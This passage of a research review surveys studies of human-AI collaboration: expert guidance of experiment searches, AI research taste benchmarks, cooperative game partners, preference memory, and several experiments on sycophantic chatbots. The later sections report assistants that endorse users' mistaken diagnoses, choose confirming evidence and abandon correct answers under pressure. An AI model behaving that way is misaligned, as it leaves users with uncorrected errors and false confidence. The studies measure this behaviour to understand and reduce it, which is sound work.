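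They tested the method on a camphor molecule settling on a copper surface. Six variables describe its position and rotation, and the person answered 24 questions by moving or turning the molecule on a screen. A physics simulation then shifted the preferred structure to the nearest stable one and calculated its energy. A lower energy means the molecule binds more strongly.

| Who answered | Searches | Energy of the nearest stable structure |
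|---|---|---|
| Two materials scientists | 4 | −1.01 to −1.03 eV |
| One non-expert | 2 | −0.76 and −0.77 eV |
| A program giving random answers | 4 | −0.64 to −0.96 eV |

Both scientists already knew the best structure. The experiment therefore showed that they could convey this knowledge to the program through 24 slider movements, but it did not test how well experts would find a structure that nobody knows. The non-expert did no better than the random answers, which averaged −0.78 eV.

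The sample was tiny, but all three people placed the molecule too high above the surface, apparently because height is hard to judge by eye, and all three chose good orientations. The simulation then corrected the height in fewer steps, on average, than it needed after random answers. An interface could therefore ask people about orientation and leave height to the calculation.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation with Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation* (Biswas, Funakubo and Liu, 2026), experts compared microscope measurements of a thin film of lead titanate, whose electrical response forms a loop. Researchers usually reduce each loop to a number, such as its area, and search for the highest value. The experts instead chose the larger and cleaner loop from each pair of measurements, and a Bradley-Terry model turned their choices into utilities.

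To save the experts' time, the program then voted in their place. For each new measurement, it found the most similar earlier one and used that one's utility to predict the experts' choices. After every 15 or 30 of these votes, an expert reviewed them and reversed the wrong ones. On average, experts reversed between 16% and 25% of the votes, with occasional jumps when the search reached an unfamiliar kind of loop.

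Biswas and colleagues conclude that the method cuts human voting by at least 75%. The saving in effort is probably smaller, because the expert still has to look at every vote to find the wrong ones. The corrections may also understate how often experts disagree with the program. An expert who sees the program's choice first may let a doubtful vote stand, and the study did not have experts vote on the same pairs without seeing the program's choices.

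The study compared this search with one in which people cast all the votes and one guided by the numerical measure of loop area. All the searches used existing data, not a live microscope. The two searches with human votes found similar places on the film, and the researchers judged the loops there to be cleaner than those with the largest area. But the experts had voted for clean loops, while the formula for area ignored noise. A fairer test would add a penalty for noise to the formula, or check whether the preferred spots led to a discovery that the others did not.

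### When the AI chooses experiments better

On research tasks with a measurable result, AI may already choose experiments better than people do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Both groups designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill.

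Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each task, meaning it needs about 43% as much computing to match that attempt. This is a demanding comparison, since a laboratory that hires one expert will usually get a weaker result. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

TasteVal compares people with models but has no condition in which they choose experiments together. It therefore provides the separate human and AI baselines needed to judge synergy, but not the joint result. Experts who do worse than the AI when working alone might still correct more of its choices than they spoil, but TasteVal can't show whether they do.

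The evidence on AI judgement is also more mixed than the TasteVal result suggests. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six frontier models read seven recent papers on language processing, propose small follow-up experiments and rank them. A separate program attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI models judged the results. They rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these as also non-obvious and going beyond the original paper. The proposing models' top-ranked experiments matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke found no clear improvement over taking the first experiment each model wrote down.

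These results are compatible. A model may tend to write its best idea first, so the order already reflects its judgement and the ranking adds little. TasteVal also rewards learning from one experiment before designing the next, while the models in rTaste had to rank their proposals before seeing any outcomes. An expert might be useful before any outcomes are known, by choosing from a list of decent proposals, but neither study tested this.

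Experts don't always make the same choice. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labeled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Its developers looked for pairs on which people agree, but they still estimate that human researchers would match the labels only 77% of the time. If three researchers each had an independent 77% chance of matching a label, their majority would match it about 87% of the time. A TASTE score measures agreement with researchers, so it can't show whether the proposals they preferred would have produced better research.

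When the AI has the same information as the expert and an experiment will settle the question, the burden of proof is now on those who want the expert to choose the experiments. The case for expert input is stronger when the expert knows something that isn't in the data, such as a faulty sensor or a supplier's change of material, or when nobody has managed to write the aim as a formula, as with the clean loops. In both situations the expert contributes information about the problem, and the AI can still choose the experiments.

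### How much a few experts can show

If expertise had made no difference in the camphor study, the one non-expert would still have had a one-in-three chance of coming last among the three people. Running more searches with the same people would measure each person more precisely, but it would not change that chance because the study would still have only one non-expert.

Small groups also make it hard to measure an average benefit. Suppose an expert's advice saves two experiments on average, with a standard deviation of three between experts. If a study of five experts found this average, its 95% confidence interval would run from 1.7 extra experiments to 5.7 saved. With 20 experts, the interval would run from 0.6 to 3.4 experiments saved.

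*Comparative Explanations* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025) tested whether explanations help people choose between pairs of solutions with several numerical outputs. Five AI researchers made ten choices without explanations and then ten with them. Their average utility rose from 1.69 to 1.83, matching that of a simulated person who always chose correctly. But because the explanations always came second, practice could have produced the same rise, even in a larger group. If half the group had started with explanations, the study could have begun to separate the effect of explanations from that of practice.

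However, a single case can be enough to refute an assumption. One engineer who votes for an experiment to get rid of it proves that a choice is not always an endorsement. Anyone who builds a utility model from such choices has to allow for that, although the case can't show how common the behaviour is or how much harm it does. The camphor study likewise proves that experts can pass on detailed knowledge through a few slider movements, at least when they already have that knowledge.

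A laboratory with only six experts could still learn a good deal about them by having each run several searches on different problems. In some searches the expert would choose from a list of options, and in others the program would choose from the same list at random. The two kinds of search would come in random order, and all would start from the same experiments. If the searches in which the experts chose consistently did better, their knowledge would be the likely reason, though another laboratory would have to repeat the test with its own staff before relying on the result.

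## Experiments with AI partners: which are preferred and which do better

When an engineer picks the next experiment from a menu, the engineer decides when the program acts. Other AI systems act alongside the person, as when a coding agent and a programmer edit the same files. People who work with these systems form preferences about the partner as well as the work, and they may not choose the partner that helps the pair achieve the most. Researchers often study this with games, where every pair gets a score.

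### Sharing targets with a faster player

In the game that Mayer and colleagues designed, a person and an AI each steer an avatar around a circular arena and catch moving targets worth up to 15 points. A target disappears once either player catches it. The person only has to click on a target, and the program works out the route. The researchers told participants to aim for the highest possible team score.

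Each of the 287 people in the analysis played with two of five AI partners. They played two three-minute rounds with each partner, one with at most five targets in the arena and one with at most 15. They chose the partner they preferred at each target density after playing with both.

All five partners plan up to three catches ahead. The Ignorant partner ignores the person's clicks, so it often catches targets that the person is already chasing. The Omit partner avoids those targets and any others on the person's path. The other three are variants of Omit. Divide stays in the half of the arena away from the person, Delay pauses between catches for about as long as the person does, and Bottom-Feeder goes for the least valuable targets.

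| Partner | Chosen, at most 5 targets | Chosen, at most 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |

When there were few targets, teams with the unpopular Ignorant partner scored highest, closely followed by teams with Omit. When there were many, the Omit teams scored slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. People chose Omit about three times as often as Ignorant, and this preference lowered their teams' scores little or not at all.

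The Ignorant partner scored more points itself than any other partner, but the people who played with it scored the fewest. If a person is two seconds away from a 10-point target and the AI, one second away, takes it, the team gets its 10 points a second sooner, but the person has wasted a trip. With 15 targets in the arena, the AI can probably find another good one nearby, so the team loses almost nothing if the AI leaves this one to the person.

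At both target densities, people tended to prefer the partner whose score was closer to their own, and they minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. When targets were few, they also avoided partners that took targets they were chasing. One participant described a preferred partner as "less like competition and more like a fellow teammate".

Neither player's own score predicted the choice of partner well, but the statistical evidence was close to neutral, so scores may still have mattered a little. People also lost very few points by choosing Omit over Ignorant, so the experiment can't show how many points they would give up for a considerate partner.

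Equal scores also can't fully explain people's preferences. Delay's pauses were meant to narrow the gap between the players, and when targets were few, people scored more with Delay than with any other partner. Yet 77% of those who compared it with Omit, the same partner without the pauses, preferred Omit. People seem to want a partner that leaves them something useful to do but doesn't slow down for their sake.

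People also noticed some kinds of waste. Bottom-Feeder was the most popular partner when there were few targets, because it left the valuable ones to the person. With 15 targets, it spent its time on nearly worthless ones while better ones escaped. People then rated it the least competent of the five partners, and its share of the choices fell from 67% to 44%.

### Setting the partner's behaviour

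A partner can also let the person decide which jobs it does. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained such a partner for Overcooked, the cooking game from the section on theory. In training, the AI received a point for every soup the pair delivered, plus a bonus or penalty for doing particular jobs itself, such as putting onions in the pot. The size of each bonus or penalty changed at random from game to game, and the AI could see the current values. It learned to play differently for each combination, so a person could later choose its behaviour by marking each job "Encourage", "Neutral" or "Discourage".

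The researchers first checked that the partner played well. They hid its settings and kept them neutral, and 59 people compared it with an AI that had trained only with copies of itself. In four of the five kitchens, pairs with the new partner delivered more soups, and most people preferred it. In the fifth, it had neither advantage.

In the second experiment, 116 people earned a bonus for every soup and played with three versions of the same partner. They chose the settings of one, could see but not change the settings of another, and knew nothing about the settings of the third. After each round they rated the partner on a 21-step scale.

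At equal scores, people rated the partner whose settings they could change 1.4 steps more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings, a slightly larger difference than the 1.2 steps for one extra soup. When people could see the settings but not change them, they found the partner more predictable but not significantly more enjoyable. When they could pick a partner for the last round, they were most likely to pick the one they could control.

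People were also less forgiving of a partner that departed from its settings when they had chosen those settings themselves. Each step lower they rated the partner on following its settings went with a drop in enjoyment of 0.73 steps when they had chosen the settings and 0.57 when the program had. At these rates, the extra enjoyment from choosing the settings would disappear if the partner followed them about five steps worse than average. However, these ratings are people's impressions, and someone annoyed with a partner may mark it down on every question. Making the partner ignore its settings at random would show how much doing so affects enjoyment.

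Some people's choices may also have cost them money. In three kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings would have earned as much or more. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value a predictable partner. But people had only three rounds in each kitchen to try nine combinations of settings, so they may not have known which combination scored best.

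People don't always prefer more direct control. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles in which they had to free a trapped car. One group had no help, a second could press a button to have an AI make some moves, and a third decided in advance how long they could sit idle before the AI stepped in. The AI always had the shortest solution. Each puzzle started with a $3 budget that fell by one cent per second and five cents per AI move, and people's bonuses depended on what was left.

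The two groups with help performed about equally well, but people with the timer viewed the AI more positively, even when they had little money left. Both kinds of help reduced wasted moves, but neither got people significantly further through the puzzles. The timer group also finished with less money than people who had no help, and this money determined their pay. The same help could have been worthwhile if moves had been cheaper.

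### Partners that infer the plan

Settings work only if people know what to ask for. Other researchers have trained AI partners to infer a person's plan from their actions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this idea. At the time, developers often trained a cooperative AI with a varied group of artificial partners that all tried to maximise the game's score. In one Overcooked kitchen the tomatoes were far away, so every artificial partner learned to make onion soup. When an AI trained this way played with someone who preferred tomatoes, it added onions to the tomato soup and made it worthless.

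To solve this, the researchers gave half of the artificial partners hidden preferences, such as a random bonus for handling tomatoes. The AI then had to score as high as it could with whichever partner it met. With a scripted player that only put tomatoes in pots, it scored 278 points, while three AIs trained by older methods scored between 16 and 23.

Sixty volunteers then tried the partners. In free play, which came first, they clearly ranked the new partner as the most helpful. When the researchers asked them to score as high as possible, all the partners did about equally well in two simple kitchens. The new partner did better in a more complex one, and in a kitchen with many kinds of orders it scored 383, against 317 to 324 for the others. Yu and colleagues point out that people who are trying to score highly may adapt to the AI. A partner's ability to adapt probably matters most when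 the person can't or won't change their plan.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied assistance games to a much larger problem. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the game Minecraft, but only the person sees the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possible plans. The pair gains one point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each wrong change.

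Standard reinforcement learning produced assistants that built almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks an assistant places are wrong, so it learns to stop placing them. AssistanceZero, the researchers' algorithm, learns to predict the plan separately from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to estimate the probability of each type of block at each position in the plan and to predict the person's next action. The algorithm then simulates possible sequences of moves by both players and favours those with the highest expected reward.

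Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that a block belongs in the wall. Placing it now earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. If the person's next move will show whether the guess is right, the assistant can work elsewhere and come back. It then earns one point 60% of the time and loses nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.6. An assistant that plans this way has a reason to start with the parts it is sure of, such as digging out the foundation once the person has marked its outline.

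Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human builders for simulating the person's side in training. Two simply maximised reward and finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of five real builders.

In simulation, the chosen assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. The researchers compared it with an assistant that predicted the person's next action, like code autocomplete, and with a version of that assistant further trained on recordings of an expert helper. These two built only 2% to 3% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues propose assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not train an assistant with RLHF, so their results don't show which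 approach is better. They left it out partly because single moves, such as a step to the left, are hard to judge.

They then asked 16 people to build the same house five times. After a practice round, each person built it once alone and once with each of three partners: the assistant trained on the expert's recordings, AssistanceZero, and an experienced human player. The order of these four rounds varied. The average helpfulness rating was 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the other AI, and 4.0 for the human. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two themselves.

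The ratings and the saved labour agree here, and finishing the same house with less work is a form of augmentation. The study doesn't test synergy, because an assistant without the plan can't build the house alone. When the researchers gave an AI the plan, ordinary reinforcement learning was enough for it to build the house easily. AssistanceZero's approach is therefore most useful when a person can act on a goal but can't easily give it to an AI.

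### Remembering preferences between sessions

In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistants that keep notes on how a user likes to work, so that the user doesn't have to keep teaching them the same preferences. The assistant writes the notes after each session, recording, for example, whether the user wants short answers or an outline first, and reads them before the next session. After 20 sessions, the notes were about one hundredth as long as the conversations.

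Most of the tests used a language model in the role of the user. Each of 100 simulated users had three preferences and asked for help with 20 problems from each of five collections, including mathematics, logic and medicine. The measure of success was the accuracy of the user's final answer. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the averages over the five collections were:

| Situation | Correct answers |
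|---|---|
| AI receives the problem and solves it alone | 67% |
| AI helps a user who has no preferences | 62% |
| AI helps a user with preferences, without notes | 42% |
| AI helps a user with preferences, using its notes | 46% |
| AI helps a user with preferences, which it knows from the start | 46% |

The notes worked as well as telling the AI the preferences in advance. But the simulated users updated their answer only when the AI's reply was both helpful and in line with their preferences, and otherwise they complained and learned nothing. Mehri and colleagues chose this artificial rule to isolate the effect of following preferences, and they acknowledge that real people may learn from a reply they dislike. Because users never updated their answer after a reply that ignored a preference, the rise from 42% to 46% shows that the AI learned the preferences, but not that real people get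 more answers right when an AI follows theirs. In every condition with a user, the final answers were also less accurate than the AI's own.

Nineteen people, all with backgrounds in computing or electrical engineering, then worked with the assistant over three sessions. The researchers gave them preferences to enforce, such as seeing pseudocode before the finished program. In the third coding session, conversations averaged 6.3 turns with notes and 10.1 without, and satisfaction averaged 3.9 out of 5 with notes and 2.6 without. The satisfaction gap arose mainly because ratings without notes had fallen from 3.8 in the first session, which suggests that people grow tired of repeating themselves.

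Mehri and colleagues did not measure whether participants' solutions were correct, so a shorter conversation could have ended in a worse program. Most of the preferences were instructions that participants had received and were supposed to state aloud. Remembering such instructions is useful, but easier than noticing a preference someone has never put into words.

### When people misjudge what they want

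It might be simpler to ask people about their preferences when they start using an assistant. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such answers predict what people choose. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, wrote descriptions of 16 emails that a project manager might have to answer, and the researchers checked them. Each email was urgent or not, easy or hard to answer, from a more or less important sender, and routine or unusual. Fifty knowledge workers each saw 15 pairs of emails and chose the one in each pair for which they would rather have an AI draft a reply. Afterwards, they ranked the four factors by importance.

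The effort of writing the reply was the only factor that significantly affected the choices. Urgency had almost no effect, yet people ranked it first on average. Lai and colleagues suggest that people remember urgent emails because they are stressful, and that a deadline sounds like a more professional reason to ask for help than wanting to avoid effort.

The researchers then tried to predict the 750 choices with three simple rules. A rule based on people's rankings was right 57.7% of the time, one that gave all four factors equal weight was right 58.9% of the time, and one based on the choices themselves was right 61.3% of the time. The last rule had an advantage because its weights came from the choices it was predicting, but it beat the first by only 27 choices.

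The result seems weaker than the complete inversion of preferences that Lai and colleagues describe. Effort came second in people's rankings, with an average rank of 2.18, close to urgency's 2.06. The rule based on these rankings turned that small gap into weights of 40% for urgency and 30% for effort. Urgency could also make people want help with routine emails and avoid it with unusual ones, so that the two effects cancel out. The data show signs of this pattern but can't confirm it.

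The researchers also found that urgency came up in 20% of the reasons people gave while choosing and in 66% of their later reflections. But each reflection covered nearly three times as many themes as each reason, so urgency's share of all themes rose only from about 20% to 24%.

Still, the study is a good reason not to build an assistant around a settings page that asks "When would you like help?", because people would have to forecast their own behaviour to answer. They don't have to do that to give an instruction such as "show me pseudocode first", which the assistant can follow whatever the reason behind it. In Mehri and colleagues' sessions, participants found that restating their preferences worked better than relying on what the assistant had learned.

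A developer could therefore ask people for instructions and also learn when to offer help from the choices they make. Asking about two actual emails would probably reveal more than asking how much urgency matters. Lai and colleagues also recommend showing people the pattern the system has found in their behaviour. A user could then correct it if, for example, she had rejected help with difficult emails only because the early drafts were bad.

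The participants chose between descriptions and never received a draft. Their choices show which emails they think they would hand over to an AI, but not which ones an AI would answer better or faster than they could.

### From games to open-ended work

The lesson about interference probably carries over best. An assistant that rewrites a paragraph while its author is editing it wastes her effort, much as the Ignorant partner wasted a player's effort by taking the target that player was chasing. A shared report with ten unfinished sections resembles the arena with many targets, because the assistant can leave the author's section alone and still find plenty to do. If only one section remains and the deadline is an hour away, leaving it to her could mean missing the deadline.

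The scores from the target game carry over less well to work such as writing a report, because in the game a point is worth the same to the team whoever earns it. An analyst who insists on writing her own conclusions may slow the work down, but she may also understand them better when a client questions them. Her wish to contribute could then be evidence of a benefit that a quick measure of the report's quality would miss, or it could be pride. To tell which, researchers would need a later measure, such as how well she explains the report or finds a mistake in it.

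These games also fix the goal in advance, and a round of Overcooked in the first controllability experiment lasted 45 seconds. In ordinary work, people may get used to a partner that annoyed them at first, or they may stop using it. Most of these experiments required people to play with the partner they were given, so they don't measure how often people would have switched it off. This matters because an assistant that saves 10 minutes per hour but is used for only three hours a day would save 30 minutes, while one that saves eight minutes per hour and is used for seven hours would save 56.

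## Experiments with assistants that agree too readily

A game partner can lose points by ignoring what the person is doing, but in problem solving a partner can also fail by following the person too closely. Suppose a student is repairing a program that predicts people's incomes. The program is overfitting, which means it has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. She thinks it is underfitting, the opposite problem, and asks a chatbot how to fix that. A sycophantic chatbot praises her diagnosis and writes code that lets the program memorise even more. The score on the training examples rises, so she accepts the code and asks for a next step based on the same wrong diagnosis.

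A user who has misdiagnosed a problem judges the code by that diagnosis, so her acceptance signals her preference but doesn't reveal the error.

Researchers have used the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views and failing to question how they frame a situation. In joint problem solving, agreeing with a mistaken idea probably matters more than flattery, because it changes what the assistant produces.

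### Debugging with an agreeable chatbot

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair. The students knew the basics of the subject but were not experts. Each student worked on one program with a more agreeable chatbot and on the other with a less agreeable one. The researchers had planted four errors in each program:

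| Program that predicts incomes | Program that predicts wine quality |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many examples of one income group as of the other | Measurements on very different scales |
| No limit on the model's complexity, so it overfits | A setting that keeps the model too simple, so it underfits |
| Data not shuffled before the split into training and test sets | Slightly more examples of one class than of the other (55:45) |
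| Categories not properly converted into numbers | Extreme outliers in the training data |

The two chatbots had to respond differently when a student was wrong and alike otherwise. The researchers therefore gave the solutions to a separate language model, which identified the student's misconceptions. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and received the same list of misconceptions. One was instructed to agree with the student, while the other had no such instructions and tended to correct whatever was on the list.

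Bo and colleagues checked the design on 160 sample questions, using another language model to compare the two chatbots' replies. When a question contained a misconception, the agreeable chatbot gave the more validating reply in 90% of comparisons, and the other chatbot gave the more accurate one in 68%. On open questions, the language model's ratings showed no significant difference in validation or accuracy. But a human rater who checked a small sample of these found the agreeable chatbot more validating, so its tone may have differed even when students were right.

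Before each session, students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program and rated 12 statements about it from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). They rated the statements again after 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot. The researchers scored each repaired program on new data, using a scale where 0% is the faulty program's score and 100% is the score with all the planted errors fixed.

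| Result | More agreeable chatbot | Less agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 5% | 49% |
| Share of the session spent in over-reliance | 47% | 3% |
| Change in mistaken beliefs | Not significant | Significant improvement |

Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and followed their advice about equally often. The gap therefore seems to come from how the chatbots responded to the misconceptions. One student asked about a problem that the wine program didn't have, received irrelevant code, and spent several turns trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

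Students' average confidence in the correct answers rose significantly with the less agreeable chatbot but not with the agreeable one. Adjusted for initial confidence, their final confidence was about 22 points lower with the agreeable chatbot, although the gap was much smaller for frequent chatbot users. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly, so the less agreeable chatbot mainly made students more confident in what was true. Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions. Their data better support the weaker claim that the agreeable chatbot left misconceptions in place, because students did not become significantly more confident in them.

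Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They noticed that the less agreeable one offered more alternatives, and they thought their programs had improved more with it. But when asked how the chatbots differed, 12 students saw no difference and five mentioned only unrelated ones, such as formatting, so 71% did not notice the sycophancy. Some students blamed the difference on how they had worded their questions. One rated the less agreeable chatbot unreliable because it had diagnosed overfitting, although the diagnosis was right.

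People can recognise sycophancy when someone asks them to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than other chatbots. Nobody had asked Bo's students to look for it, and they were busy with a difficult task. They would also have needed to know that their idea was wrong to recognise that the agreement was unwarranted.

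The study included only 24 students from one university, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported test runs from roughly 17 to 72 percentage points for the difference in improvement. The less agreeable chatbot was unusually well informed because the model that prepared its list had the solutions. An ordinary chatbot may miss a mistake entirely. The researchers encouraged students to state their own theories, which gave the agreeable chatbot more to agree with. Every student used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether the agreeable one was worse than no help.

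### More accurate but less popular

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was told to correct errors and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The default version had no special instructions. The mildly agreeable version was told to start by agreeing and raise any concerns gently, and the most agreeable version was told never to contradict the user.

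The researchers first tested all four on standard sets of questions. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the AI to accept a wrong answer. The last column shows how much people's emails improved in a later experiment:

| Version | General knowledge, no pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Average gain in email quality (scale of 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | 0.34 |
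| Default | 54% | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly agreeable | 54% | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Most agreeable | 54% | 8.7% | 0.24 |

The instructions barely changed how many questions the AI could answer, but they strongly affected whether it kept a correct answer when a user objected.

Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version 3.7 out of 5 for respecting their views, and the most agreeable one 4.5. They were less satisfied with the objective version than with any other and trusted it less than the default. The two agreeable versions did not score significantly higher than the default on any of these measures.

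People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They lost confidence in their opinion in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the default. Losing confidence can be reasonable after hearing a good counterargument.

In the other experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, went through at least two rounds of feedback from the AI and made all the changes themselves. People who used the objective version added the most words, about 15 on average, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions of the AI.

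This null result is weak evidence that sycophancy is harmless in writing. The emails were easy, and a language model graded them in half-point steps, so it may have missed differences that a reader would notice. After adjustment for the quality of the first draft, the 95% confidence interval for the objective version ran from 0.13 points worse than the default to 0.18 points better. An advantage of 0.18 would be substantial, because the average gain from the whole process was only 0.30 points. All four versions, even the most agreeable, were also instructed to point out weaknesses in the draft.

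The ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers either. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in policy discussions, where the main disagreement is often about values. They also instructed their objective version to be direct and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Bo's less agreeable chatbot often corrected students in a friendly tone, and students rated it as highly as the more agreeable one. A developer could separate the effects of manner and disagreement by giving the same corrections in a warm style and a blunt one.

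### When agreement does harm

Both studies fit the explanation that agreement harms the joint outcome when the person has a misconception that matters to the task and cannot check it. Many of Bo's students were in that position, whereas someone who received the wrong headphones knows what happened. But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and participants, so comparing them can't confirm the explanation.

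"Cannot check" also needs a more exact meaning, because people can sometimes check a result without being able to check the idea behind it. Bo's students could see their program's scores on both training and test data after every change. They could tell from the scores that a change hadn't worked, but not whether the diagnosis was wrong or the code had a fault.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a simpler case in which the AI controlled the evidence. They asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting with the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many narrower rules also fit 2-4-6, such as "each number is two more than the last". In each of three rounds, people gave their best guess and said how sure they were. Between rounds, the AI gave them another set that followed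 the rule.

Suppose someone is 80% sure of the narrower rule and 20% sure that the numbers only have to be even. The AI offers the example 8-10-12. If that set is ten times as likely to come up under the narrower rule, she should become 98% sure, provided the AI picked it without regard to her guess. But if the AI picked it to match her guess, she should still be only 80% sure, because she would have seen it whichever rule was true. She becomes overconfident because she doesn't know how the AI chose the example, even if she has no wish to be right. Batista and Griffiths prove that a group of rational people misled in this way gets no closer to the truth on average, while each person tends to become surer of their own guess.

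The experiment used GPT-5.1 with five sets of instructions:

| How the AI behaved | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Enthusiastic praise, no instructions about sets | 11.8% | not given |
| Sets chosen to match the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
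| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default AI did about as badly as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who received praise made the discovery no less often than those using the default AI, which suggests that the choice of evidence did more harm than flattery did. The most useful examples also made people much less confident, so a developer who took rising confidence as a sign of progress would have chosen the wrong AI. However, the game is artificial, and people could not propose and test their own sets.

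Ordinary chatbots without an answer key can also repeat a person's mistakes back to them. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o and then submit a final version. For each additional wrong item in a person's first list, GPT-4o's advice contained 0.26 more wrong items on average. People whose errors reappeared in the advice also ended with less accurate rankings.

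This pattern doesn't prove that the AI deferred to the person. If an item looks useful but isn't, the person and the AI might both choose it independently. Koyuturk and colleagues also point out that a language model may repeat words simply because they are already in the conversation. The researchers could have measured the effect of the person's list by asking the AI to rank the items before it saw the list.

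The largest experiment goes against the idea that sycophancy usually makes decisions worse. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes first.

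The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet compared with no chatbot, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart.

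Instructing a second chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%, and the movement towards the middle almost disappeared. This chatbot also reduced errors, by 0.10 or 0.04 standard deviations depending on the statistical controls, so the extra agreement may have removed some of the benefit. People found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, but they were more certain of their choices after using it, at least on tasks without a correct answer.

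These results are compatible with Bo's. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, whereas Bo and colleagues compared two chatbots, and an assistant can help overall while helping less than a franker one would. The harm from agreeing also depends on the kind of mistake. A chatbot can agree that someone's tax bill is probably high and still help her correct her estimate by explaining how the tax bands work. But if it accepts a wrong diagnosis of a bug, all the code that follows may address a problem that doesn't exist.

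People who at first misunderstood the task's instructions seemed to benefit at least as much as others. The ordinary chatbot brought their choices closer together by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. So a misconception that the person can't check doesn't make agreement harmful unless the agreement also crowds out information that would have corrected the mistake.

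Assistants may agree too readily about personal conflicts because they have only one side's account. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a real past conflict with an AI. Those who used a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they had been right, were less willing to repair the relationship and trusted the AI more. Nobody could measure who had been right, so the study shows that sycophancy affected people's judgement, but not that it made their judgement less accurate.

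### Remedies within a session

Training people to ask better questions has had limited success. Koyuturk and colleagues showed all participants a video about sycophancy halfway through their experiment. About half then learned five ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a question and asking for criticism, while the others learned general rules for clear prompts. After the training on countering sycophancy, the AI was much less likely to copy the positions a person had given to wrong items. But it repeated just as many of those items, and people's final rankings were no more accurate.

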